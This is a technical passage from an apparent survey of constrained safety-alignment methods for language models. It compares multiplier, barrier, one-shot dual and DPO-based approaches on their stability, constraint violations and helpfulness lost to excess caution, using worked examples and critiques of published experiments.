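With w₀ = 20, β = 1 and a policy step of 0.1, each unpenalized update in the two-reply example raises the log-odds by about 0.04, and each penalized update lowers them by about 0.32. The policy's p moves in a sawtooth between roughly 0.075 and 0.10. The penalty is on for about one update in ten, so the weight averages about 2.1, which is the right value, λ*, without anyone having to know λ*.

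This chatter stays almost entirely on the safe side of the limit. The average cost never exceeds the limit by more than 0.01, compared with about 0.03 in the multiplier's swing above. The danger is a weight too large for the step size. With w₀ = 300, a single penalized update would take p from 0.10 to about 0.0005, and the policy would need more than 2,000 updates to recover. PPO's restriction on the size of each update should prevent a drop that large, but a developer still has to choose w₀ and the learning rate together.

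### What limits a barrier's step

A barrier's weight depends only on the current margin, so it has no memory either. If the steps are small enough, the policy in the two-reply example moves steadily to its resting point. The largest stable policy step shrinks with μ, from about 1.8 for μ = 0.1 to 0.14 for μ = 0.01 and 0.014 for μ = 0.001. The step of 0.1 in the multiplier example would therefore be stable for the first two values of μ but would make the policy oscillate for the third.

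For a method such as ZO-LBPG, which promises never to cross the limit, the margin restricts the step as well. With one constraint, the cap that keeps the barrier objective improving limits the step size to

1/(M + 10Mμ/m_low + 8μb²/m_low²),

where m_low is the cautious estimate of the margin, b bounds how fast the margin changes and M bounds its curvature. With M = 1, b = 0.5 and μ = 0.05, the cap is 0.063 at m_low = 0.1 and 0.00095 at m_low = 0.01. The policy slows almost to a halt as it nears the limit, and this costs it some reward.

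### ZO-LBPG against a multiplier on a synthetic task

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a multiplier method. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) had tested ZPGPD-HF only on a synthetic problem with ten states and four actions. Both methods learn from people's comparisons between the current policy and slightly altered ones. Liu and colleagues guarantee that ZPGPD-HF comes close to meeting the limit on average over training. A policy that was well over the limit for half of training and well under it for the other half could satisfy this guarantee.

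The first comparison used a synthetic problem with six states, three actions and three safety constraints. Chen and colleagues built the safety scores to conflict with the reward, so the best unconstrained policy broke all three limits. Training started from a policy that met them, with margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. In the low-noise version, 64 simulated evaluators answered each query, and each update used 1,024 pairs of trajectories. The high-noise version used eight evaluators per query and 256 pairs per update. Each run lasted 2,000 updates, with ten random seeds.

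| Method | Noise | Policies over a limit | Worst margin | Worst margin, altered policies | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG (barrier) | Low | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG (barrier) | High | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF (multiplier) | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| ZPGPD-HF (multiplier) | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The reward gap is how far a policy's reward falls below that of the best policy that meets all the limits. The gap was 1.44 at the start. The barrier closed about 60% of it with low noise and 35% with high noise, while the multiplier closed 94% and 88%. The barrier kept the policy within the limits but gained much less reward. The multiplier's figures slightly overstate its performance, since a policy that breaks the limits can earn reward that no feasible policy could.

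Gradient noise explains little of the multiplier method's constraint violations. Chen and colleagues gave ZPGPD-HF the lower-variance gradient estimator from ZO-LBPG, the barrier method. This estimator generates both responses in a pair from the same random seed. The share of violating policies fell only from 66.6% to 64.1%, and the reward gap stayed at 0.08. They conclude that the oscillation of the multipliers causes the violations. Reducing noise did improve ZO-LBPG's reward. Doubling its number of pairs cut the reward gap from 0.58 to 0.48, and removing the shared seeds raised it to 0.65, with no violations in either case.

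The 66.6% figure depends on how violations were counted and how the method was tuned. A policy counted as violating if it broke any of the three limits. Even with a single limit, a policy that swings evenly around it exceeds it about half the time, however small the swings. Chen and colleagues also picked the multiplier's step sizes to bring its average margin as close to zero as possible. That is a fair way to test the guarantee of Liu and colleagues, but a developer who wanted few violations would have chosen different step sizes. Across the settings Chen and colleagues tried, the violating share ranged from 33% to 83%.

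More importantly, neither method's objective had a KL penalty, which provides the damping in the two-reply example. The multiplier's step was also about 4.5 times the policy's. The threshold of 1/16 doesn't carry over exactly to a different problem, but a multiplier should be expected to oscillate under these conditions. A test with a KL penalty and a slower multiplier would be better evidence about Safe RLHF.

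### The same comparison on a language model

For the second test, Chen and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences. They froze the model and trained eight numbers that shift its activations. Four of these numbers act along directions that separate unsafe responses from safe ones, and the other four along directions that separate more helpful responses from less helpful ones. The safety numbers were set high at the start of training, so that helpfulness could increase only if the margin shrank.

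The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF scored each response, and Chen and colleagues converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 5. The two training methods received only the answers of 256 simulated judges per query, whose choices depended on these scores. The limit required an average harmlessness score of at least 2.25. The starting model met it with a margin of 0.89 and had a helpfulness score of 2.39. Each method ran for 300 updates with the same three seeds, and a single run with no constraint served as a reference.

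| Method | Policies over the limit | Over by two standard errors | Worst margin | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, feasible policies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG (barrier) | 0% | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF (multiplier) | 43.5% | 31.3% | −0.51 | 2.94 | 2.86 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | 91.4% | −1.03 | 3.52 | – |

Average helpfulness over the last 100 updates was 0.35 higher than the starting model's with the barrier and 0.55 higher with the multiplier. The gain was 0.47 for the multiplier policies that, like the barrier's, met the limit, which is 0.12 more than the barrier's gain.

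The barrier's worst margin, +0.025, probably reflects measurement noise rather than a near violation. Each margin is an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05, and the barrier's margin settled near 0.17, so chance alone would produce an estimate about that low across 900 measurements. The multiplier's worst margin, −0.51, is ten standard errors below zero, so that violation was real.

In the conversion that Chen and colleagues used, a harmlessness score of 2.25 corresponds to a cost of about −1.4 on Safe RLHF's original scale, where zero divides harmless responses from harmful ones. The worst multiplier policy averaged 1.74, a cost of about −0.1, so a response with that score would still just count as harmless. The run without a constraint ended up clearly on the harmful side, with a margin of about −0.9, equivalent to a cost of about +1.0. The multiplier policies' violations were therefore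 milder than "over the limit" suggests, though they could still be harmful because an average can hide many harmful replies.

The multiplier λ also started at zero, and it can't rise while the policy is within the limit. The policy therefore trained on helpfulness alone at first, which made the first violation almost certain. Dai and colleagues started λ at 0.5 or 1. The multiplier's step size was again larger than the policy's, at 0.4 against 0.15.

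The test also differs greatly from ordinary fine-tuning in other ways. It trained only eight parameters, and larger updates to a whole network could make either method behave differently. It used three seeds, too few to show much about rare failures. The simulated judges followed exactly the formula that both methods assume, and each run needed about 157 million of their judgements, far more than people could provide. The barrier's inventors also ran the test themselves and tuned the competing multiplier method. The test is still useful evidence that a barrier can keep a language model within a limit that a multiplier repeatedly crosses, but it does not reliably measure how often a well-tuned multiplier would cross it.

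### Whether violations during training matter

Oscillation and unsafe policies during training may not matter if only the final model reaches users. In Safe RLHF, two networks score the responses produced during reinforcement learning, and nobody has to read them, so a harmful response that is deleted after scoring hurts no one. Chen and colleagues concede that temporary violations may be acceptable in ordinary optimisation, where only the final solution matters. Stooke and colleagues likewise note that errors do no harm when a program learns to play a game.

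Most developers also can't avoid unsafe policies, because the model they start with is already unsafe. Alpaca-7B was far over the limit before its safety training began. People had to read its harmful responses anyway, since training a cost model requires labelled examples of harm. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy just inside it produces nearly as many harmful replies as one just outside.

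*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, however, argues that a guarantee about the average over training isn't enough, because developers usually release the last model. If the policy is still oscillating when training ends, its safety depends on when the developer stopped. Based on the estimated margins, a developer who stopped the language-model test at a random update would have had a 43.5% chance of ending with a model over the limit.

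But this is a reason to check the final model, not to keep every earlier one safe. Dai and colleagues already compared several checkpoints and chose among them. A developer who did the same with ZPGPD-HF could expect a feasible model with a helpfulness of about 2.86, compared with 2.74 for the barrier method. For a chat model trained in isolation with automatic scorers, this seems the better choice, provided the developer measures the chosen checkpoint again on new responses.

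Unsafe policies during training matter more when people outside the training process are exposed to them. Chen and colleagues point out that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy policies from partway through training. In their own method, people read responses from the current model and altered versions of it at every update, so an unsafe policy exposes these evaluators to harmful text. A company that keeps training a model on conversations with real users has the same problem, because each policy is the released one for a while.

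Stooke and colleagues had physical damage in mind, such as wear on a robot's parts. A language model that learns by using real tools is closer to that robot than to a game player, because deleting the transcript doesn't undo a sent email or a deleted file. In such settings, it could be reasonable to accept a loss of 0.12 in helpfulness to stay within the limit throughout training. This would give less protection than it seems to, however, because a limit on average harm still allows individual harmful actions, and one may be enough to cause lasting damage.

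## Finding the multiplier without oscillation

The multiplier oscillates because the policy and λ are updated in turn, so each is adjusted to an outdated version of the other. The Lagrangian doesn't require alternating updates. With a KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy for every value of λ, so a developer can find λ* first and then train with λ fixed at that value.

### A search over one number

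For a fixed λ, the training problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward. The exact solution from ordinary RLHF therefore applies:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r − λc)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Under this policy, β times the KL divergence equals the average of r − λc minus β·ln Z(x). Substituting that into the Lagrangian cancels everything except β·ln Z(x) and a term for the limit, which leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

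D(λ) = β·E_x[ln E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λd.

The inner average runs over the reference model's responses to one prompt, and the outer average runs over prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives D's slope and curvature, which make D easy to minimise. The slope is d − E[c], the limit minus the average cost of π_λ. The curvature is the variance of the cost among π_λ's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Because a variance can't be negative, D is convex and the average cost never rises as λ increases. If the slope is negative, π_λ is over the limit and λ is too low, and if it is positive, λ is too high unless it is already zero.

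In the two-reply example with β = 1, D(λ) = ln(½e^λ + ½e^(2−λ)) − 0.8λ. A developer who knows that λ* lies between 0 and 5 can keep halving the interval:

| λ tried | Probability of the risky reply | Average cost | Slope of D | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.047 | −0.905 | +0.105 | lower |
| 1.25 | 0.378 | −0.245 | −0.555 | higher |
| 1.88 | 0.148 | −0.704 | −0.096 | higher |
| 2.19 | 0.085 | −0.830 | +0.030 | lower |

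Halving the interval ten times locates λ* = 2.10 to within 0.005. The guesses fall on both sides of the limit, but testing them takes only arithmetic, so no model has to be trained at any of them. At the minimum, D is −0.168, which equals the best objective achievable within the limit (a reward of 0.20 minus a KL penalty of 0.368).

The usual multiplier rule also works on the dual function if π_λ replaces the half-trained policy. It approaches λ* without overshooting as long as η times the curvature stays below 1. In the example, the curvature is at most 1/β, so with β = 1 any η below 1 avoids overshooting. If the policy instead learns by gradient steps of 0.1, the threshold for η is 0.00625.

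All this depends on the KL penalty, because without one λ* doesn't determine the policy.

### Solving for the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this calculation into a training method. Their main version, MoCAN, uses existing reward and cost models. To illustrate the dual function, they sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with Safe RLHF's models and minimised D on the stored scores. The result is a fixed penalty with a weight calculated from the limit. A developer can reuse the same scores to find λ for a different limit or a different β, whereas trying another hand-picked weight takes a full training run.

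The policy then trains once, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a supervised alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO turns the formula for the ideal policy around, so that the reward becomes β·ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves a loss for each pair:

−log σ(β·ln[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β·ln[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)]),

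where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the other one. MoCAN draws the preferences at random, and y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ of the difference in their r − λ*c scores. In the two-reply example the scores are 2.10 and −0.10, so the cautious reply wins 90% of the comparisons, and the policy that fits those comparisons gives the risky reply 10% of the time.

Huang and colleagues define the limit as a required improvement over the reference model's average cost. Adding the same constant to the costs of all responses to a prompt then doesn't affect whether the model meets the limit, so a cost model trained only on comparisons is good enough. The drawback is that the limit no longer refers to a line between harmless and harmful, which was the main reason for preferring a limit to a weight.

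PeCAN, their other version, needs no reward or cost model. It trains one policy with DPO on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons, and uses each policy's log-probabilities, relative to the reference model's, as scores. A third DPO run produces the final model. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the log-probabilities tracking the true preferences imperfectly.

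They also checked whether the calculation predicts the results of training. For each of eight required improvements between −1.4 and 5.4, they computed λ, trained a model and measured how much safer it had become. The predictions were close, and the models nearly met their constraints. This is good evidence for the method, but over a modest range. By comparison, Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's average cost by almost 19 in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

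With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the MoCAN models were the safest at any given level of helpfulness. This doesn't show that computing λ works better than adapting it, because the Safe RLHF model used for comparison differed in other ways. It came from the first of three rounds, was trained with PPO instead of DPO, and was a single model compared with a series of MoCAN models with different weights.

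*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports less favourable results. It computes λ in the same way for two 3-billion-parameter models, then uses r − λc to choose the best of several sampled responses. The computed value was a good choice, since smaller values broke the limit and larger ones gave up more helpfulness than the limit required. Even so, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods tested, whether learned scorers or GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Choosing among samples doesn't change the model that produces them, so this is a test of λ more than of one-shot training.

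### Other methods built on DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced C-DPO, which keeps adjusting λ but trains a new policy for each value. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) introduced PD-DPO and compared it with several earlier methods, including SACPO by Wachi and colleagues.

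| Method | How it finds λ | Models to train | Safe RLHF model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | Minimises D on stored scores | Reward, cost, final policy | Round 1 | Safer at equal helpfulness |
| PeCAN | Minimises D on stored log-probabilities | Helpful policy, safe policy, final policy | Round 3 | Worse |
| C-DPO | One DPO run per update of λ | Reward, cost, a policy per update | Round 1 | More reward, higher cost |
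| SACPO | Developer chooses it | Helpful policy, final policy | Round 3 | Worse |
| PD-DPO | Developer chooses it, or 20 adaptive steps | Helpful policy, final policy | Round 3 | Worse on safety prompts, better on TruthfulQA |

Du and colleagues obtained the PeCAN and SACPO results on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

In the last two columns, the DPO methods did well against Safe RLHF's first model and badly against its third, which had two more rounds of red-teaming and newly labelled data. Those extra data could easily matter more than how each method sets λ.

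**C-DPO.** Liu, Zheng and Sun started λ at 0.5. After each DPO run they sampled four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, measured the average cost and moved λ by 0.04 times the violation. It settled near 0.4. The procedure returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit of zero, so it doesn't rely on the last one. On 2,000 test prompts, with five responses each, the scores were:

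| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu, Zheng and Sun conclude that C-DPO earns much more reward than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. But the Safe RLHF model's cost was 11.64 below the limit, so it gave up more reward than the limit required. The C-DPO run with λ = 1 is closer to it in cost and still has 2.51 more reward. C-DPO also started from a model already trained on the BeaverTails safety data, whereas Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B.

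C-DPO simplifies the preference labels by always preferring the response with the higher r − λc, instead of drawing the preference at random. In the two-reply example, the cautious reply would then win every comparison for any λ above 1, and the DPO loss would keep falling as the risky reply's probability went to zero. The trained policy is therefore no longer π_λ. C-DPO can still correct λ, at least when training covers many different prompts, because it measures the cost of the model it has trained.

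**SACPO and PD-DPO.** SACPO applies the formula for π_λ in two stages, which is possible because exp((r − λc)/β) is exp(r/β) times exp(−λc/β). DPO on helpfulness comparisons gives the factor exp(r/β). A second DPO run on safety comparisons, with the helpful model as its reference and β/λ as its KL strength, gives the factor exp(−λc/β). In the two-reply example, the helpful model gives the risky reply odds of 7.39 to 1, and multiplying by exp(−2 × 2.10) lowers them to 1 to 9, as required. The developer has to supply λ.

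Du and colleagues derive their loss differently, by expressing the cost of a response through the probabilities that the helpful model, the new policy and π_ref assign to it. But π_ref cancels out of their formula, which leaves, for a given λ, the loss of SACPO's second stage. They report that PD-DPO did better than SACPO, although the SACPO model they tested used β/λ = 0.025, the same value as PD-DPO at λ = 4. The difference probably comes from training details, such as the second stage's starting model, rather than from the method.

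Despite its name, the main version of primal-dual DPO is a fixed-penalty method, in which Du and colleagues set λ to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Their convergence theorem covers a different version, which updates λ from human safety labels and returns a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the last policy.

They also trained an adaptive version, which starts from the λ = 2 model and updates λ for 20 steps using one of Safe RLHF's cost models. At the chosen limit of 1.495, the adaptive model scored −3.05 for harmlessness (the negated cost) and −9.96 for helpfulness. This is worse on both measures than the model with λ fixed at 3, which scored 10.60 and 0.14 with the same scorers, yet the text reports that the adaptive version improved performance significantly. Raising the limit by 0.005, to 1.5, increased the adaptive model's helpfulness by 5.7. Something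 is wrong with either the table or the text, and until that is resolved, the adaptive model's results can't be relied on as evidence.

The clearest advantage of these methods is that they need less hardware. Du and colleagues trained the fixed-λ version on a single 96-gigabyte processor, while Safe RLHF used eight 80-gigabyte ones. Their ranking of the methods is less certain. They found that P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, did about as well as PD-DPO and worse than Safe RLHF. But in the human evaluation by Pandit and colleagues, P-SACPO came much closer than Safe RLHF to matching the new model's harmlessness.

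### Predicting the next update

A developer who wants to keep adjusting λ during reinforcement learning can change the updates instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, whose example without a KL penalty had standard updates moving ever further from the solution, proposes looking one step ahead. Each round first computes a provisional policy and a provisional λ. It then goes back and makes the real update using the gradients at those provisional values. In the language-model experiment, only λ gets this treatment, and in a cheaper form. The update replaces the latest gradient g_t with

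2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}).

The added difference adjusts λ for where the violation is heading. If the policy is still over the limit but improving quickly, λ rises less or even starts to fall. Over training, the differences sum to the current violation, so λ becomes the running total of past violations plus a term for the current one.

In the two-reply example, this correction adds exactly as much damping as one update of delay removes. With β = 0.1 and both step sizes at 0.1, each swing is about 81% of the size of the one before, compared with 85% without the correction. With a multiplier step of 1, the figures are 80% and 95%. The correction therefore matters most when the multiplier step is large. It is too small to make up for a moving average that lags by nine updates.

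The main theorem shows that the distance to the solution, measured by the KL divergence for the policy and the squared error for λ, is at most a constant times ρ^(t−1) after t steps, for some ρ below 1. The bound applies to the last policy, not just to an average. The theorem requires a strictly feasible policy, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min. For a real network, convergence is guaranteed only to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on p_min. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so p_min can't be larger than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, and a bound that depends on it may not mean much in practice.

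The paper illustrates the theorem with a problem similar to the two-reply example. One reply earns a reward of 1 and may appear at most 30% of the time, β is 0.05, and both step sizes are 0.6. The optimistic method converges, but the standard one doesn't. Near the solution, standard updates make the errors grow by about 2% per step if the policy and λ updates both use the old values. If the λ update used the new policy instead, the errors would shrink by about 1.5% per step. With a λ step size below 0.24, they would shrink whichever policy the λ update used. The standard method therefore fails because of the combination of large steps and stale values, not because of the constrained problem itself. The illustration is still relevant to Safe RLHF, which also uses stale values because of its moving average.

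The language-model experiment used PPO and Safe RLHF's scorers to train Alpaca-7B. The step size for λ was 0.5, more than ten times Safe RLHF's 0.04, and was chosen to make standard training unstable. At this step size, the optimistic version met the limit and had higher reward and better safety scores than the standard version. This shows that the correction makes training more tolerant of bad settings. Whether it improves on a well-tuned multiplier is still untested.

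### Where the calculation can go wrong

One-shot methods avoid oscillation because they take no feedback from the policy during training, but this also means that they can't correct errors in the calculated multiplier.

Estimating λ from a finite sample of stored responses, all from the reference model, biases it upward. Suppose a developer samples four replies to each of many copies of the two-reply prompt. In one copy out of 16, all four replies are risky, so no weight can lower the cost there. Bringing the overall average down to −0.8 then requires a lower cost on the other copies, which makes the estimate of λ about 2.70 instead of 2.10. A policy trained with that weight would give the risky reply 3% of the time instead of the permitted 10%. With 16 replies per copy the estimate is about 2.15, and with three no λ is large enough to bring the average down to −0.8.

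Huang and colleagues saw the same bias on Alpaca-7B. Their estimates of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but were too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits. More samples help only if the reference model produces safe replies reasonably often. If it gives a safe reply to a prompt one time in 1,000, 128 samples will contain no safe reply 88% of the time.

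Rare harmful replies cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous. If the reference model in the two-reply example gives the risky reply one time in a million, a sample of 128,000 replies will probably contain none. The limit will then seem to be met without a penalty, and the calculation will return λ = 0. But with β = 0.1, the ideal policy for λ = 0 multiplies the odds of the risky reply by e²⁰, about 485 million, and gives it almost every time. DPO on stored responses might never find this reply. Reinforcement learning might find it, in which case an adaptive multiplier would start to rise, but a λ computed beforehand would stay at zero.

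Theory is little help in choosing the sample size. The inference-time paper proves that the estimate approaches λ* as the sample grows, but its error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. For the two-reply example with β = 1 and a search range of 0 to 5, reducing the sampling part of the bound to 0.1 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ responses per prompt. Since 16 are actually almost enough, the bound is far too loose in this example. Nothing better is available for harder cases.

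At small β, the calculation may not describe the ideal policy. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher on r − λc gets about 22,000 times the weight. When scores are spread over several points, as they are on Safe RLHF's scales, the best of the 128 samples for a prompt tends to outweigh all the others. The calculation then predicts the cost of picking the best of 128 responses, while the ideal policy would favour better responses that are too rare to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues' predictions may have been accurate partly because DPO doesn't move a model all the way to the ideal policy either.

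A computed λ, like a hand-picked weight, has less room for error when β is small. If λ is 5% too low in the two-reply example, the policy gives the risky reply 12% of the time when β is 1, but 25% of the time when β is 0.1. A developer would therefore still need to measure the trained model's cost on new responses. If the cost misses the limit, the developer would adjust λ and train again, as C-DPO does. Starting from a computed λ would probably save several runs.

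Keeping the multiplier fixed at λ* also affects the policies produced during training. In the two-reply example, small gradient steps at λ* move the policy steadily to p = 0.10 without overshooting. A policy that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, much as it would with a barrier, while one that starts over the limit stays over it until the end. This isn't guaranteed for a large network, and Huang and colleagues started from an unsafe model and evaluated only finished models, so their results don't test it. Comparing a precomputed multiplier with ZO-LBPG from the same feasible start would show how much of ZO-LBPG's safety during training depends on its barrier.

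## Helpfulness lost to excess caution

A harmlessness limit lowers helpfulness even when training works perfectly. In the two-reply example, it cuts the average reward from 1.76 to 0.20. Over-conservatism is any loss beyond what the limit requires, and people use the word for two problems. One is an unneeded margin, where the policy ends up well under the limit although going closer would have increased the reward. The other is refusing harmless requests. Dhillon and colleagues mention language models that wouldn't explain how to "kill" a process in Unix, which only means stopping a program.

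A policy can have either problem without the other, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is zero, half of all prompts are harmless, and the cost model gives −1 to an answer to a harmless prompt and −3 to a refusal. A policy that answers every harmless prompt is at the limit if its replies to harmful prompts average +1. A policy that refuses every harmless prompt is at the limit if that average is +3. The refusing policy has no margin, yet it is less useful to ordinary people and more useful to attackers. Peng and colleagues warn that safety compensation of this kind can leave some responses too restrictive and others unsafe.

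Conversely, a policy might answer every harmless prompt but respond so cautiously to harmful ones that its average cost falls far below the limit. This margin would then reduce its reward only on harmful and borderline requests.

### The price of an unneeded margin

In a convex problem, the loss in the objective from keeping a margin below the harm limit has a lower and an upper bound. A policy's objective f is its average reward minus the KL penalty, and f* is the best value of f within the limit. By the definition of the optimal multiplier λ*, every policy satisfies f + λ*·m ≤ f*, where m is its margin. The lower bound on the loss, f* − f, is therefore λ*·m.

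The earlier argument about barriers also gives an upper bound. If the policy is the best one for some constant weight w, its shortfall is at most w·m. Together,

λ*·m ≤ f* − f ≤ w·m.

In the two-reply example, with β = 1 and λ* ≈ 2.10, the bounds are fairly tight unless the weight is far too high:

| Source of the margin | Weight w | Margin m | λ*·m | Actual loss | w·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
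| Fixed penalty of 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.105 | 0.221 | 0.239 | 0.263 |
| Fixed penalty of 5 | 5.00 | 0.199 | 0.418 | 0.521 | 0.997 |
| Multiplier after a violation | 2.27 | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.123 |
| Barrier with μ = 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

A fixed penalty above λ* causes a permanent loss of helpfulness, while the multiplier's loss is temporary. The multiplier's row shows the policy at the most cautious point of the swing described earlier. With more training, λ would fall and the loss would shrink, but a model released at that point would keep the loss. A rectified penalty loses about 0.11 at the lowest point of its sawtooth and recovers within about ten updates.

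For a given μ, the barrier causes a permanent loss of helpfulness, but the loss can't exceed μ per constraint because w·m always equals μ. L3M divides its barrier terms by the number of constraints, which keeps the bound on its total loss at μ.

Developers who use a penalty or a multiplier can quickly calculate the upper bound by measuring the finished model's margin and multiplying it by the final weight. If the margin is 0.2 and the weight is 0.1, the model has lost at most 0.02 in helpfulness, which is hardly worth another training run to recover. The bound assumes that training found the best policy for that weight, which is never certain for a real network.

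The lower bound shows why a large margin can reduce reward very little. If harmlessness requires giving up little reward, λ* is close to zero. Peng and colleagues' results look a little like this. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF ended far under the limit and lost reward, while their own method ended even further under it and gained reward. The limit clearly didn't require Safe RLHF's loss, and the margin doesn't explain it either, since the model with the larger margin did better. Less effective training is a more likely cause.

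### L3M against a learned multiplier

Dhillon and colleagues ran one of the two published comparisons between a barrier and a multiplier on a language model. In their test, the multiplier was the more cautious method.

They started from LLaMA-7B, which had only general pretraining, and trained it to imitate the responses in UltraChat, a large set of instructional conversations. They also trained two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. Each fine-tuned model had to reach a minimum average score on both. If cost is the negated harmlessness score, a minimum score of 3 is the same as a cost limit of −3. Because the scorers learned only from comparisons, no particular score marks the boundary between harmful and harmless.

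The rival method trained models with learned multipliers, following Moskovitz and colleagues and Dai and colleagues. The paper measured success by the task loss on held-out conversations, which is the average negative log-probability per token and which the paper calls perplexity. Lower values are better, and ordinary fine-tuning with no constraints reached 0.805.

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with learned multipliers | Loss with L3M |
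|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – | 0.804 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 0.809 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 4 | – | 0.817 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 0.816 |

L3M and the multiplier method both met the minimums in all three shared settings, but the multiplier models overshot them and had a higher task loss. With both minimums at 3, the constraints raised the loss by 0.009 under L3M and by 0.017 under the multiplier. Dhillon and colleagues attribute L3M's lower loss to the barrier's better weights.

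The differences are tiny in absolute terms. A gap of 0.008 means that the multiplier model gave the correct next token about 0.8% less probability on average. The ±0.3 that the paper reports around every figure is the standard deviation across test conversations, not the uncertainty of the mean. With about 1,700 conversations, the standard error of each mean is about 0.007, roughly as large as the gap. But both models were tested on the same conversations, so the uncertainty of the difference is probably much smaller. The L3M losses also rise as the minimums get stricter, which would be unlikely if noise dominated them.

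L3M's length experiment is a better reason for doubt. Ordinary fine-tuning produced responses of 121.6 tokens on average, which is already within the range of 112.5 to 125 tokens, so imposing that range should not raise the loss. Yet the L3M model trained with that range had a loss of 0.810, which is 0.005 higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. This difference is about as large as the gap between the two methods. The bound can't explain the difference, because μ had fallen to 10⁻⁶ by the end of training. Either training never reached the barrier's optimum, or two runs can differ by this much by chance.

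The multipliers may also have been poorly tuned. Dhillon and colleagues say that learning the multipliers was extremely sensitive to the learning rate, but they give neither the rate they used nor results for other rates. The overshoot suggests that the multipliers hadn't settled, since a multiplier that has settled must be zero if its constraint is met with room to spare. The starting model scored low on both measures, so the multipliers probably rose for much of the single pass through the data and were still too high when it ended. L3M's schedule, by contrast, guarantees that by the last step, the barrier has almost no effect inside the limit.

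A larger problem is that neither method was maximising helpfulness. The objective was to imitate UltraChat, and helpfulness was only a constraint. A model that overshoots the minimum helpfulness score is more helpful than required, according to the scorer, and this would count as a success in Safe RLHF's version of the problem. Dhillon and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of their multiplier method to save memory, so it isn't quite the method that Dai and colleagues used.

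The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that, in a single training run with little tuning, a barrier with a shrinking μ can meet its constraints with less excess than a learned multiplier.

### Why ZO-LBPG stops short of the limit

In the other comparison, by Chen and colleagues, the barrier method, ZO-LBPG, was the more cautious one. Its final helpfulness score was 0.12 below that of the multiplier policies that met the limit. This caution comes mostly from ZO-LBPG's safety guarantee rather than the logarithm, which explains why the two experiments seem to conflict.

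Because ZO-LBPG subtracts an allowance for error, a, from its estimate of the margin, its weight is μ/(m − a). The policy rests where this weight equals λ*, which happens at a margin of

m = a + μ/λ*.

An ordinary barrier would rest at μ/λ*. The allowance is added on top, and reducing μ does nothing to remove it.

Rough numbers from the language-model test fit this formula. The allowance was 2.86 standard errors, or 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing the barrier's final policy with the unconstrained one gives a crude estimate of λ*. Helpfulness was 0.78 higher without the constraint and the margin about 1.07 lower, so each unit of margin reduced helpfulness by about 0.7. With μ at 0.05, the formula gives 0.14 + 0.07 = 0.21. The margin actually settled near 0.17, which Chen and colleagues describe as roughly one confidence width from the limit. At the same rate, a margin of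 0.17 reduces helpfulness by about 0.12, the same as the gap between the barrier and the multiplier's feasible policies.

A developer could reduce this loss by measuring harm more precisely. Halving the allowance would take about four times as many responses per step, or 4,096 instead of 1,024.

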